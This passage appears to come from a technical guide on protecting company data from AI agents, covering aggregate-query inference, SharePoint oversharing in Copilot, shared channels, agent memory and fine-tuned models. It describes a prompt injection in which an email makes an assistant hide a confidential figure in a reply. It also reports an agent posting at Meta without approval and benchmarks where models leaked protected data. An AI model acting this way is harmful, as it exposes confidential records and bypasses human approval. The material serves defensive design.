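Firms often let employees see totals but not individual records. Suppose Eva, a financial analyst, is allowed to ask for the combined value of any group of contracts. She learns that the twelve Norwegian contracts are worth $14.2 million and that the eleven with customers other than Lund are worth $12.9 million. She can then work out that Lund's contract is worth $1.3 million, although the database never returned that figure.

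This problem arises when an employee gets totals over records they can't otherwise open. It doesn't arise under Ana's row policy, because her totals include only contracts she is allowed to open.

The usual defence is a minimum group size. If the database only returns totals for five or more contracts, Eva can't get Lund's alone, but she can still get totals for groups of twelve and eleven. A minimum of twelve would block the group of eleven, but she could then add the firm's 50 Swedish contracts to both groups, and the difference would still be $1.3 million.

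Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed in 1979 that much stricter limits fail too. They considered databases that refuse both very small groups and groups that include almost everyone, since a total for everyone but Lund would also give her away. Their method needs a way to split the database into two large parts. Suppose 4,000 contracts are with northern customers and 6,000 with others, and Lund is in the north. Eva asks for four totals:

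| Group | Total value |
|---|---|
| Northern contracts | $310.0 million |
| All other contracts | $420.0 million |
| Northern contracts, plus Lund's | $310.0 million |
| All other contracts, plus Lund's | $421.3 million |

The first two totals count every contract once and add up to $730.0 million. The last two count Lund's twice and add up to $731.3 million. The difference is again Lund's $1.3 million, even though every group contained at least 4,000 contracts. Eva didn't need to know which part Lund was in. Denning and colleagues call the dividing condition a tracker. They found that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. A minimum group size high enough to rule out trackers would also rule out most of Eva's legitimate questions.

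The firm could limit how many totals an employee may request, but even a limit of four a day, which is too low for an analyst, would allow this method. It could also refuse to total a group that is nearly the same as an earlier one. That would block the requests for the groups of twelve and eleven, but it would also block many ordinary reports, and two colleagues could get around it by each requesting one of the totals. Comparing totals over time causes a similar leak. If Eva asks for the Norwegian total every morning and the firm signs one Norwegian contract on Tuesday, Wednesday's increase is the value of that contract.

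Eva would have to think of these calculations herself, but an agent may do them as part of its job. Suppose she asks which customers contribute most to Norwegian revenue. An agent that can request only totals might request the total for all twelve contracts, then the total with each customer left out in turn. Those thirteen permitted queries would give it the value of every contract, probably within a minute, without Eva doing anything wrong. A check that evaluates each query separately would not stop it.

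### Making totals safer

The database can make its answers less exact. If it rounded to the nearest million, Eva would get $14 million and $13 million, and could conclude only that Lund's contract is worth between $0 and $2 million. But an agent could repeat the subtraction with different contracts added to both groups and average the results to get close to $1.3 million.

Differential privacy is a more rigorous version of this idea. The database adds random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing any one contract barely changes the probability of each answer. To hide a contract, the noise usually has to be at least about as large as the contract's value. An error of $2 million would hardly matter in a total of $730 million but would make the Norwegian total of $14.2 million unreliable. Each additional answer weakens the protection, so the database has to keep count of the answers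 it gives. Lahjouji and Colaco list this accounting as an open problem for agents, which may send many queries in one session.

For small groups of valuable contracts, fixed reports are more practical. The firm decides which totals Eva needs, such as revenue by region and quarter, and checks that nobody can subtract one total from another to work out a single customer's figures. Her agent can read the reports but can't define new groups. If Eva needs a different breakdown, a colleague has to approve it. This takes longer, but the colleague can notice if the new breakdown differs from an existing report by only one customer.

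## When employees' existing permissions are too broad

Suppose Ben went on holiday two years ago without knowing who would cover for him, so he gave everyone in the firm access to a folder with 30 of his contracts, then forgot about it. Ana can therefore open 230 contracts, although the firm wants her to read only 200. When her agent searches for discounts with a token that names her, the contract store checks her permissions, which include Ben's folder, and returns the 22% discount.

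Tokens, search filters and row policies don't help when permissions are too broad, because they enforce whatever permissions the firm has recorded, including mistaken ones.

### How files end up open to everyone

According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. That includes widely shared files they don't know about, so employees may think Copilot exposed a file they could have opened all along.

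SharePoint keeps files in sites, each with its own owners and members. Microsoft has observed that employees often upload files without checking who can open the site, and that some would rather share with a large group than pick individuals. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) adds other causes, such as a privacy setting that opens a site to the whole organisation, or a folder whose permissions no longer match those of its site. Employees can also share with a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which automatically includes every internal user. Smaller groups become a problem when they remain in place after they are no longer needed. If the firm added Ana to the group for a pricing project in 2023 and nobody has reviewed the group since, she can still open the project's files.

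A company-wide sharing link works for any employee who has it, but Microsoft says Copilot can't find the file for an employee until that person redeems the link, usually by opening it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a test with a document about an invented camera. When someone used a second account to ask Copilot about the camera, it found nothing. After that account opened the link, Copilot used the document in its answer.

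| How Ben shares a file | When Copilot can find it for Ana |
|---|---|
| With "Everyone except external users" | Without any action by Ana |
| With a link for specific people, including Ana | Without any action by Ana |
| With a company-wide link posted in a Teams channel | After Ana opens the link |
| With a company-wide link sent to Ana by email or Teams chat | Usually without any action by Ana, because Microsoft redeems the link automatically for up to 100 individual recipients |

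Counting company-wide links therefore overstates what Copilot can reach. One forgotten group permission, like the one on Ben's folder, may expose more than dozens of unopened links do.

### Why obscurity no longer protects these files

If employees have shared 5,000 files with the whole firm and skimming each one takes a minute, one person would need about 83 hours to skim them all. Few people would bother, and Bargury says companies relied on that friction, but Copilot can search the same files in seconds.

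Employees can come across overshared files without looking for them. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that employees once had to know what to search for, whereas Copilot can bring one up in response to a question about everyday work.

John's December 3, 2026 Fortune article opens with a fictional disclosure of this kind, from a comedy sketch that Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, made for TikTok. In the sketch, Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

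The evidence that similar things happen in practice comes mainly from Bargury's remark about "many cases". Bargury's company, Zenity, is a vendor that raised $125 million in August and benefits when companies take the danger seriously. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* also summarises an earlier wave of complaints, to which Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide.

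### What the CoreView survey measured

In a July 2026 survey reported in CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over concerns that it could expose confidential SharePoint data. The 279 respondents were IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, and 86% were in the United States. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions.

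The 66% includes both cancellations and delays, and the delays may have been short. Copilot sales also grew during this period. *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) cites Microsoft's figures of 15 million paid seats in one quarter and 20 million in the next. The 20 million seats were still less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's installed base.

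CoreView also reports that 73% were concerned that AI was already surfacing sensitive information internally. In *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, Palmer (2026) instead describes the 73% as the share of organisations delaying or cancelling deployment that gave this concern as their reason. CoreView's own description is probably safer to use. Either way, the figure measures concern about disclosures, not how many occurred.

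CoreView's survey found that 63% of organisations postpone or limit reviews of user access because they take too much time, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them.

### Microsoft's clean-up plan

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot and publishes a plan for reducing it. In an optional pilot, a customer gives Copilot to some employees and limits it to at most 100 popular, low-risk sites. The customer then extends Copilot to everyone while fixing permissions, and afterwards keeps monitoring them. Stout (2025) estimates in *Foundational oversharing protection for Microsoft 365 E3 customers* that the pilot takes two to four days, the wider deployment two to four weeks, and the last phase a month or more. Stout works for Microsoft, and four weeks looks optimistic for the wider deployment given how many companies struggle to finish access reviews.

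Some of the easiest steps prevent new oversharing. Microsoft recommends changing the default sharing link from the whole organisation to specific people and hiding "Everyone except external users" from the menu where employees choose whom to share with. With these settings, Ben would have had to name a colleague or ask for help, which is a minor inconvenience. But neither change removes access to the folder he has already shared.

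Microsoft also suggests archiving sites that nobody uses. Employees can't open an archived site, and Copilot leaves it out of its answers. This could make many old contracts inaccessible at once, though somebody has to confirm that the firm no longer needs ready access to them.

### Finding widely shared files

Microsoft offers administrators two kinds of report. Snapshot reports show current permissions, including which sites are open to the most people and which sites a particular employee can open. Activity reports show what employees shared widely in the last 28 days. Microsoft recommends running the snapshots quarterly and the activity reports monthly.

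Ben's folder wouldn't appear in an activity report, because he shared it two years ago. The snapshot would include its site, but a high number of permitted users doesn't prove a mistake, since everyone should be able to open some files, such as the holiday calendar. If the calendar and Ben's contracts are both on sites open to 4,000 people, somebody still has to work out which one is the problem.

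A separate Microsoft tool looks for sensitive files and checks whether they have labels. According to Minasyan, its default assessment runs weekly on the 100 most active sites. A forgotten folder is more likely to be on a less active site, so the firm should add assessments for the places where it keeps contracts and personnel files.

A firm needs at least one Copilot licence or a separate SharePoint management licence to get the full set of reports. Some customers without either can still get activity reports, but not the snapshots that would reveal Ben's folder.

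### Asking the owners to review access

Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* describes how site owners review access to their sites, since, for compliance reasons, administrators can't see the details of individual files. An administrator picks sites from a report, and each site's owner gets an email with a link to a list of who can open what. The owner removes any access that looks wrong and marks the review as complete.

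Ben is well placed to judge whether the whole firm needs his contracts. But he has to read the email and understand the list, which can count the same person several times. If 40 people can open a folder through a group, ten by name and 20 through links, the list's total is 70, even if some people appear in all three sets. Administrators can customise the email, partly so that owners don't mistake it for a scam.

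If Ben ignores the request, the review stays "pending" and the folder remains open to the same people. Some sites have no owner, so the firm has to find one before it can request a review. The process doesn't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files. Microsoft also limits reviews started from its main permissions report to 1,000 per calendar month, so a firm with 3,000 sites to review would have to spread the requests over three months.

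In the meantime, an administrator can restrict a site to a chosen group, which overrides its existing permissions. This stops both Ana and her agent from opening Ben's contracts. It also shuts out people with a good reason to use the site if the administrator forgot to include them.

### Making links expire

Since spring 2026, administrators have been able to set a maximum lifetime for company-wide links. In *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026), Office 365 for IT Pros gives the permitted range as seven to 730 days and sees no reason to allow more than 60. That may be too short for contracts. If Ana opens a price schedule once a year to prepare a renewal, a 60-day link will have expired by the next renewal, and she'll have to ask for access again.

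The expiry limit is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026), an existing link gets an expiry date only when somebody uses it after the policy starts. An unused link in an old email therefore remains valid. Expiry also has no effect on Ben's folder, because he shared it with a group.

Existing expiration policies don't govern Microsoft's new "hero links", according to the company's *The Next Generation of File & Folder Sharing* (2026). In October and November 2026, Microsoft began giving every file and folder a hero link as its single main link. By default this link works only for people added by name, which is safer than a company-wide default, but employees can widen it to the whole organisation. A firm that set a 60-day limit in the spring may wrongly assume that the limit covers everything employees share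 now.

### Excluding sites from search

A firm that can't quickly fix a site's overly broad permissions can hide the site from Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that keeps a site's files out of Copilot and organisation-wide search but leaves permissions unchanged. Ben's folder would again be hard for Ana to find, but she could still open it if she did.

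The setting hides the site from everyone, including people who are supposed to use it. If the firm excluded its whole contract store, Copilot could no longer find contracts for Chen, who is allowed to read all of them. Microsoft warns that excluding too many sites makes answers less accurate and less complete. The setting isn't available for OneDrive, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it can take over a week to take full effect. For an urgent leak on a large site, restricting access to a chosen group is better.

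Copilot used to make an exception for files the employee had recently opened. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was removing this exception, so anyone following older advice may misjudge what the setting hides.

Companies can also label individual files and use data loss prevention (DLP) software to keep Copilot from using them. However, a code error disclosed in February 2026 let Copilot summarise some labelled emails anyway.

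### Starting with approved sources

The opposite approach is to let Copilot search only approved sites. Microsoft offered this as Restricted SharePoint Search, which allowed up to 100 sites. Its main advantage over an exclusion list was that new sites were left out until somebody approved them, rather than being searchable until somebody noticed the risk.

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* explains that employees could still use Copilot with files outside the approved list if they owned them or had previously opened them. The feature also narrowed ordinary search for employees who didn't have Copilot. A list of 100 sites may cover only a small part of a large company's content, so Copilot would often fail to find things that employees were allowed to see.

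Microsoft blocked new use of Restricted SharePoint Search from July 31, 2026 and will switch the feature off on January 31, 2027, according to *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Microsoft won't convert the approved lists into exclusions, so sites that a firm had kept out of search may become discoverable unless its administrators act before then. A firm with 3,000 sites and 100 approved ones would have to exclude the other 2,900 to get the same result, and Microsoft warns against overusing exclusions in this way. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, adds that the replacement may require extra licences.

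A firm can still give Copilot to only a few employees at first. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends this, along with excluding any site that might be confidential and reopening sites when there is a business need. However, the firm may never expand beyond this pilot. *'Every copilot pilot gets stuck in pilot'* (Goldman, 2025) takes its title from a joke by Brian Vecci of the data-security company Varonis.

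### Repairing permissions or detecting misuse

Many suppliers argue that companies should prioritize correcting permissions. Syskit calls correct permissions the "best and only way" to guarantee a secure deployment and describes other tools as band-aids or refinements. CoreView's chief executive, Simon Azzopardi, argues that Copilot stops being a board-level risk once a company fixes its SharePoint permissions.

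Bargury thinks keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is a never-ending job, which he compares to "Whac-a-Mole" in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He advises companies to assume that agents will find such data, and to focus on detecting when they do and "reacting fast". All three companies sell what they recommend.

The work is endless if employees create new mistakes faster than reviews fix them. Suppose a firm has 600 overshared folders, employees add 50 a month, and reviews fix 40. The backlog grows by ten a month, and Bargury is right that the work never ends. If safer defaults cut new cases to 20 a month, the same reviews clear the backlog in 30 months. That is slow, but the firm can start with the folders that hold contracts and personnel files.

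Bargury has a stronger point about data outside SharePoint. He notes that agents use employees' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. An agent on Ana's laptop might open an old spreadsheet of discounts that a colleague emailed her, and fixing SharePoint permissions wouldn't prevent that.

Detection also has a serious weakness, because the alert comes after the agent has read the record. The monitoring software also needs a way to identify improper reads, since the contract store allows them. For example, it could raise an alert whenever an account manager's agent opens a contract that belongs to another manager's customer. But a firm that can write this rule could usually enforce it in the store and prevent the disclosure.

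For contracts, the case for repairing permissions first is stronger, and companies can exclude the files from search until then. Detection is more useful for mistakes nobody anticipated, and administrators can use each alert to find another folder that needs repair. Bargury himself recommends "defense in depth", so he isn't telling companies to leave such folders open.

### The Meta incident

Detection matters more when permissions change suddenly, as they did at Meta in March 2026. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who had asked the question followed the flawed advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised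 engineers for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Mann, who broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, blames an agent that acted without approval. Meta put more emphasis on the person who followed the agent's advice. Its spokesperson said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by making other checks. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. The agent posted without permission, but a person made the change that exposed the data. An employee also told The Information that other security issues had contributed.

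As Nik Kairinos of the safety company RAIDS AI told ITPro, the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". A monthly or quarterly permissions report could easily miss a two-hour exposure, but an automatic alert on any change that opens sensitive data to a large group could catch it within minutes. The firm could also require a second engineer to approve such changes before they take effect, whether a colleague or an agent suggested them.

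## Answers read by several people and models trained on company files

Even when every permission is correct, an agent can disclose a record by posting its answer where unauthorized people can read it. Suppose Chen adds an agent to a chat channel that Ana and Ben also follow. He asks it for the highest discount the firm agreed to this year, and the agent sends the contract store a request with a token that identifies him. The store checks that Chen is allowed to read all 10,000 contracts and returns the matching passage. The agent then posts its answer in the channel, where Ana and Ben can read terms from a contract that neither is allowed to open.

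*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, gives a similar example. A chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, but some members of the channel aren't, so the agent could disclose salaries to them. South explains that OAuth was meant for programs that act for one person, and that no popular protocol supports shared agents. The delegated tokens described earlier also name a single subject, so the contract store can't use them to determine who else will read the answer.

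South's example is imagined, but *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) lists four serious flaws from 2025 as real cases of the same pattern. In all four, an attacker planted instructions or impersonated an employee, so they are weak evidence of how often colleagues learn secrets from an ordinary channel.

### Using only what every reader may open

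In the Microsoft paper *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that an assistant may use a document only if every participant in the interaction may open it. Under their rule, ordinary software must check this before the text reaches the model. For an email, the participants are the sender and all recipients, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone who can read it.

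In the channel with Ana, Ben and Chen, the rule gives:

usable contracts = (what Ana may read) ∩ (what Ben may read) ∩ (what Chen may read)

The agent can use only the 20 contracts that all three readers may open. With Chen's rights alone, it would draw on 10,000 contracts, including 9,980 that at least one reader may not open. The limits on the agent and the task, described earlier for a single requester, can reduce the set of 20 further.

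| Who will read the answer | Contracts the agent may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | 200 |
| Ana and Chen | 200 |
| Ana, Ben and Chen | 20 |
| Chen and an equally cleared colleague | 10,000 |
| Ana and a contact at one of her customers | 1 (the customer's own) |

A developer could easily make the mistake of putting the IDs of all three readers into one permission filter for a search index. The search would then return every passage that at least one of them may read, which means all 10,000 contracts because Chen is among them. The software has to apply the filter separately for each reader and keep only the passages that all three may read.

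Kolhe recommends working out which permissions all the readers share before the agent searches, and giving it a credential limited to those permissions so that it never fetches the restricted data. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such permissions, but the advice follows from the rule whichever product a firm uses.

### A secret in an ordinary reply

Bhatt and colleagues use an email assistant to show why the rule is needed. Applied to Ana's firm, their example starts with Ben sending Ana a friendly email that contains a hidden prompt injection. When Ana asks her assistant to draft a reply, it reads Ben's email, looks up a confidential figure in her files and hides it in harmless-looking words in the reply. Ana sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, and Ben recovers the figure because he knows what to look for.

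Ana's review doesn't help, because the draft looks normal. Software that searches emails for injections will miss some of them, and the request itself may not look suspicious, since Ana's manager might send her an honest email asking for the same figure. Whether the answer is a leak depends on who will receive it, and filters that scan the reply often don't take that into account.

Under the rule, when the assistant drafts a reply to Ben, it may search only material that both he and Ana can open. The figure never reaches the model, so it can't appear in the draft in any wording. An old email usually has no access control list, but the firm could use its sender and recipients as the list. The same protection applies when Ana and Ben write a document together and Ana asks an assistant to improve a paragraph.

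### When little is left to answer from

The number of documents the agent can use can only fall as more people join a channel. If the firm puts all its account managers in one channel, there may be no contract that all of them are allowed to read. The agent could then use price lists and templates, but it couldn't answer Ana's question about discounts. Employees who keep getting empty answers will probably ask the agent privately and paste the result into the channel, which no permission check would catch.

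Firms can avoid some of this by choosing channels carefully. In a channel for one customer's team, where everyone may read that customer's contracts, the rule removes nothing the team needs. It removes the most in large general channels, where an answer drawn from confidential contracts would also do the most damage.

### When the readers change

Suppose only Ana and Chen are in the channel on Monday. The agent answers from Ana's 200 contracts, as the rule allows. Ben joins on Thursday, scrolls up and reads Monday's answer. The agent's check was correct on Monday, but it didn't cover Ben.

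The simplest remedy is to hide earlier messages from new members, if the chat program allows it. Otherwise, the software can store a list of sources with each answer, check the list when somebody joins, and hide from the newcomer any answer based on contracts they are not allowed to open. If any employee can join a channel without approval, the firm should treat all employees as readers from the start.

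If the software hides Monday's answer from Ben but leaves it in the agent's context, he could still learn the hidden terms by asking the agent to summarise the discussion so far. So the software also has to remove the answer from the context before the agent replies to a group that includes Ben.

Document permissions also change. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a secure system must handle changing access lists, but they leave this to future work.

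### What an omission reveals

An agent can reveal that confidential information exists even when it withholds the details. If Ben asks in the channel about a company called Lund, and the agent replies that it can't discuss the Lund acquisition here, Ben has learned about the acquisition. A vaguer refusal can also reveal that there is confidential information if the agent refuses only when it has found something to withhold.

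*Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, covers how an agent should word a refusal. Software decides who may see a resource, and a model then plans a separate response for each person. The planner's instructions forbid it to mention the confidential information, to say that only a certain colleague has access, or to refer to the list of authorised people. It should decline politely and offer something that isn't sensitive, such as a project's public timeline.

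A fixed notice is safer than a refusal that the model writes. The agent could end every answer in the channel with the same sentence, stating that it used only documents everyone there can open. Because the sentence always appears, Ben can't tell from it whether anything is missing. Ana can still see from it that she might get a fuller answer by asking privately.

### Private replies and consent

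When Ana asks about discounts in the channel, the agent can post an answer based on the 20 shared contracts and send her a private one based on her 200. The agent must write the private answer in a separate context, because otherwise its contents could turn up in the agent's next message to the channel. Ana can still decide to copy the private answer into the channel herself.

Bhatt and colleagues also allow an exception with explicit consent. If a person reviews the assistant's drafts before they go out, the assistant may ask for permission to use a document that a recipient can't open. An assistant that sends messages on its own must leave the document out.

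Asking Ana to approve the source helps more than showing her the finished draft, which in the email attack looks like a normal reply to a colleague. A request to use a confidential revenue report in a reply about a meeting would look strange and give her a reason to refuse.

Asking Ana for consent makes sense when the material comes from her own mailbox, but her right to read a contract doesn't include a right to share it. The assistant should send the request to whoever is entitled to share the contract, perhaps Chen, and name both the document and the people who would see it. Frequent requests would weaken this safeguard because, as South warns, people who get too many approve them by reflex.

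### A separate answer for each reader

The agent could also write a separate answer for each of the three channel members, using only what that person may read. Ana's answer would draw on 200 contracts, Ben's on a different 200 and Chen's on all 10,000. This approach is a poor fit for a channel, because the members would be discussing answers that don't match, but it is reasonable for a weekly report that each employee receives separately.

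The safe way to do this is to run three searches with three separate contexts. Putting everything in one context and telling the model who may see what is cheaper, but *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models do this unreliably. In the study, 26 models each controlled access to a protected resource, such as a salary database, and handled requests from several simulated employees. Some employees had access, while others didn't and sometimes lied about it. The privacy score measures how well a model avoided disclosures, and the utility score measures how well it served people who had access. Both scores are out of 100.

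| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting confidential information and serving those people well. Privacy tended to decline as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was.

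The simulated employees used false claims and role-play to get at the data. Ana wouldn't do that, so the scores probably overstate the risk from honest colleagues. But with separate contexts, the firm doesn't need to rely on the model to withhold anything from Ana, because the text used for her answer contains only what she is allowed to read.

### Notes in a shared memory

An agent's memory can carry information between people who never share a channel, as happened with the saved note from Chen's comparison of liability caps. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), agents that work together commonly either share all their memory, which leaks private information, or keep separate memories, which prevents them from learning from one another.

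*GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory serves many people. In its office setting, an average of 18 people write to one memory over about 240 messages, and some of them later ask for facts that they may not see or that somebody has asked the agent to delete. The agent knows who is asking and what the access policy is. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and memory design | Useful answers | Access failures | Deletion failures |
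|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, plain retrieval | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4, retrieval with policy information | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full history in context | 90.3 | 19.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, retrieval with policy information | 79.9 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

The 15.8% was the lowest access failure rate in the office setting across all six models and seven memory designs. Access failures include leaks, but also cases where the agent should have refused or redacted its answer and chose another kind of response. Many of the questions were deliberately indirect, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents often failed to apply a policy they had been given.

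Software can apply the policy instead. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that blocks other users' private notes in the search index, so a search for one user can't return them. It also describes an earlier design, Collaborative Memory, which records each user's and agent's permissions and stores private and shared notes separately.

A private label protects Chen's note from Ben but also hides it from a legal colleague who may read all the same contracts. In a more precise method that follows from the rule for channels, the software records the contract number of every contract that contributed to a note, and an employee may retrieve the note only if they may open all of those contracts. Chen's comparison used all 10,000 contracts, so only colleagues who may open all of them can retrieve it. If a customer moves from Ana to Ben at noon, the next check applies the new permissions to old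 notes too. The software can also find and delete every note that used a given contract.

This makes broad notes nearly useless to most employees. Only Chen and people with similar access can read a note that combines one of Ana's 180 unshared contracts with one of Ben's. The agent should save a separate note for each customer where it can.

Storing less also limits exposure. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes shared workspaces that keep settings, generated code and finished outputs, but never the conversation. Colleagues get access as owners, stewards or viewers. But these roles apply to the whole workspace, so if a finished chart includes the discount for Ben's customer, every viewer can see it.

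Shared context is also becoming a standard office feature. In November 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Workspaces, where employees and agents work from the same context, according to NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026). Before using such a feature, a firm should find out whether it checks the permissions of only the person who asks or of everyone in the workspace.

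### Models trained on company files

A firm can also fine-tune a model on its documents. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of documents, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model fine-tuned on the firm's contracts may write better drafts in the firm's style. It may also repeat or paraphrase Ben's 22% discount when Ana asks a question, and no contract store would check her permissions, because the agent wouldn't be opening a contract.

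Bhatt and colleagues argue that the usual protections are too weak for models trained on company files. Removing names and other personal details from the training data does not remove business secrets such as discounts. Differential privacy normally hides single records, but Ana is not allowed to read 9,800 of the contracts, and hiding what such a large group has in common would require so much noise that the model would learn very little.

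Under the same rule, an employee may use a fine-tuned model only if that employee has permission to open every document the model was trained on. The firm then has to decide which documents to train on and which employees will use the model.

Suppose three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chen, work with three documents. Ana and Chen may read the first, all three may read the second, and Ben and Chen may read the third. Bhatt and colleagues draw such permissions as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to every document that person may open. A group of people and a group of documents form a safe combination, called a biclique, when every person in the group has a line to every one of the documents.

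| Training documents | Who may use the model | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | Ana, Ben and Chen | 3 |
| First and second | Ana and Chen | 4 |
| Second and third | Ben and Chen | 4 |
| All three | Chen | 3 |

Training on two documents can serve two people, while training on all three serves only Chen. The last column counts the lines in each combination, which Bhatt and colleagues use as a measure of how much it covers. Finding the best combination exactly takes too much computation for a large company, so they use a shortcut:

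1. Take one of the access lists that actually occur, such as "Ana and Chen".
2. Collect every document that all the people on the list may open. Here these are the first and second.
3. Add anyone else who may open all of those documents. Here there is nobody.
4. Multiply the number of people by the number of documents, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.
5. Repeat for every other list, discard combinations with too few people or documents, and keep the one with the highest product.

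Without the minimum number of users in step 5, the method would recommend a model for one person. In Ana's firm, Chen alone with all 10,000 contracts scores 10,000, Ana and Chen with Ana's 200 contracts score 400, and all three colleagues with the 20 shared contracts score 60. If the firm requires at least three users, it gets a model trained on 20 contracts, which may be too few to be worth the effort.

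If the administrator already knows who needs the model, the graph is unnecessary, because the software can select the documents that everyone in that group may open. A model for the entire company can then learn only from documents that every employee may open.

The rule also applies to fine-tuned models. An agent can use one to answer in a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is entitled to use that model. If Ben joins Ana and Chen but isn't entitled to use a model trained on Ana's contracts, the agent has to stop using it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest using a general public model when there is no fine-tuned model that all the participants are entitled to use.

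Another approach is to keep one base model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that computing and maintaining such variants takes more resources as the number of roles grows. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents LOCKET, a system in which a key in the prompt selects the adapter. The key doesn't change what the adapter has learned, and anyone who steals it gets the same answers as its owner. The firm would still have to choose the training documents for each adapter by the same rule.

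### What Microsoft deployed in Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft offers a first version of their method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's files. As Microsoft describes the process, an employee chooses SharePoint files and the security groups that should have access to the model. The product leaves out files that those groups can't access, and it suggests other groups that would allow it to train on more of the files. Afterwards, only members of the chosen groups can use the model in agents.

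Microsoft says tuned agents follow the access lists of their training data and return only information that the user may access. That is accurate when training ends, but later changes to the lists don't change the model. In its answers to customers' questions, Microsoft advises treating each model as a copy of its training data, because changing or deleting the original files doesn't change the model either.

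Under the group check, Ana loses access to the model if she leaves the sales group. But if she stays and the firm restricts one of the contracts used in training, she can still use a model that has learned its terms. The firm must then withdraw the model from everyone who may no longer read that contract, or retrain it without the contract. Preparing the data and training can each take up to a day, and employees must also review several batches of examples. The firm must do the same work after a valid request to delete somebody's personal data.

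A mistaken permission is also harder to undo after training. If the firm had tuned a model for all employees while Ben's forgotten folder was open to everyone, the product would have accepted his 30 contracts as training data. Closing the folder later would protect the files, but it would not remove what the model had learned from them.

Few companies have used the product. Early access required at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to a notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft would pause new tuning by August 20, 2026 while it moved the feature to Copilot Studio, with a public preview starting in September and general availability in December. Existing tuned agents keep working during the move. Microsoft (2026) has also begun a private preview of Frontier Tuning, which adapts agents to a company's data and workflows and will be able to use transcripts in Copilot Studio.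 A firm that trains on transcripts will have to decide who may read each conversation before it can apply the rule.

For Ana's firm, contracts are poor training material because customers change hands and terms change with each renewal. The firm could instead fine-tune a model on templates and style guides that the whole sales department may read. The agent would then retrieve the current terms for each question, with a permission check for everyone who will see the answer.

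## Controls that act after the agent has read a record

An agent sometimes has good reason to read a record that it must later keep from someone. Suppose Chen asks his agent to compare discounts across all 10,000 contracts and then, in the same conversation, to email Ana advice about her renewal. Chen is allowed to read every contract, so the contract store correctly returned them. But the 22% discount for Ben's customer is still in the model's context when it writes to Ana.

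A mistaken permission or a failed check can let an agent read a record it shouldn't. The model's own judgement, a filter for sensitive content, or software that tracks where each piece of information came from may still stop the agent from disclosing it.

### Early tests of the model's judgement

Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested whether models could apply a simple access rule to data in their prompts. They generated a fictional company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained a question, the record of the employee it concerned, five other employees' records and the rule. Under the rule, employees could see all their own data, but a colleague's data only if they worked in human resources or supervised that colleague. The model had to return the requested value or a fixed refusal sentence.

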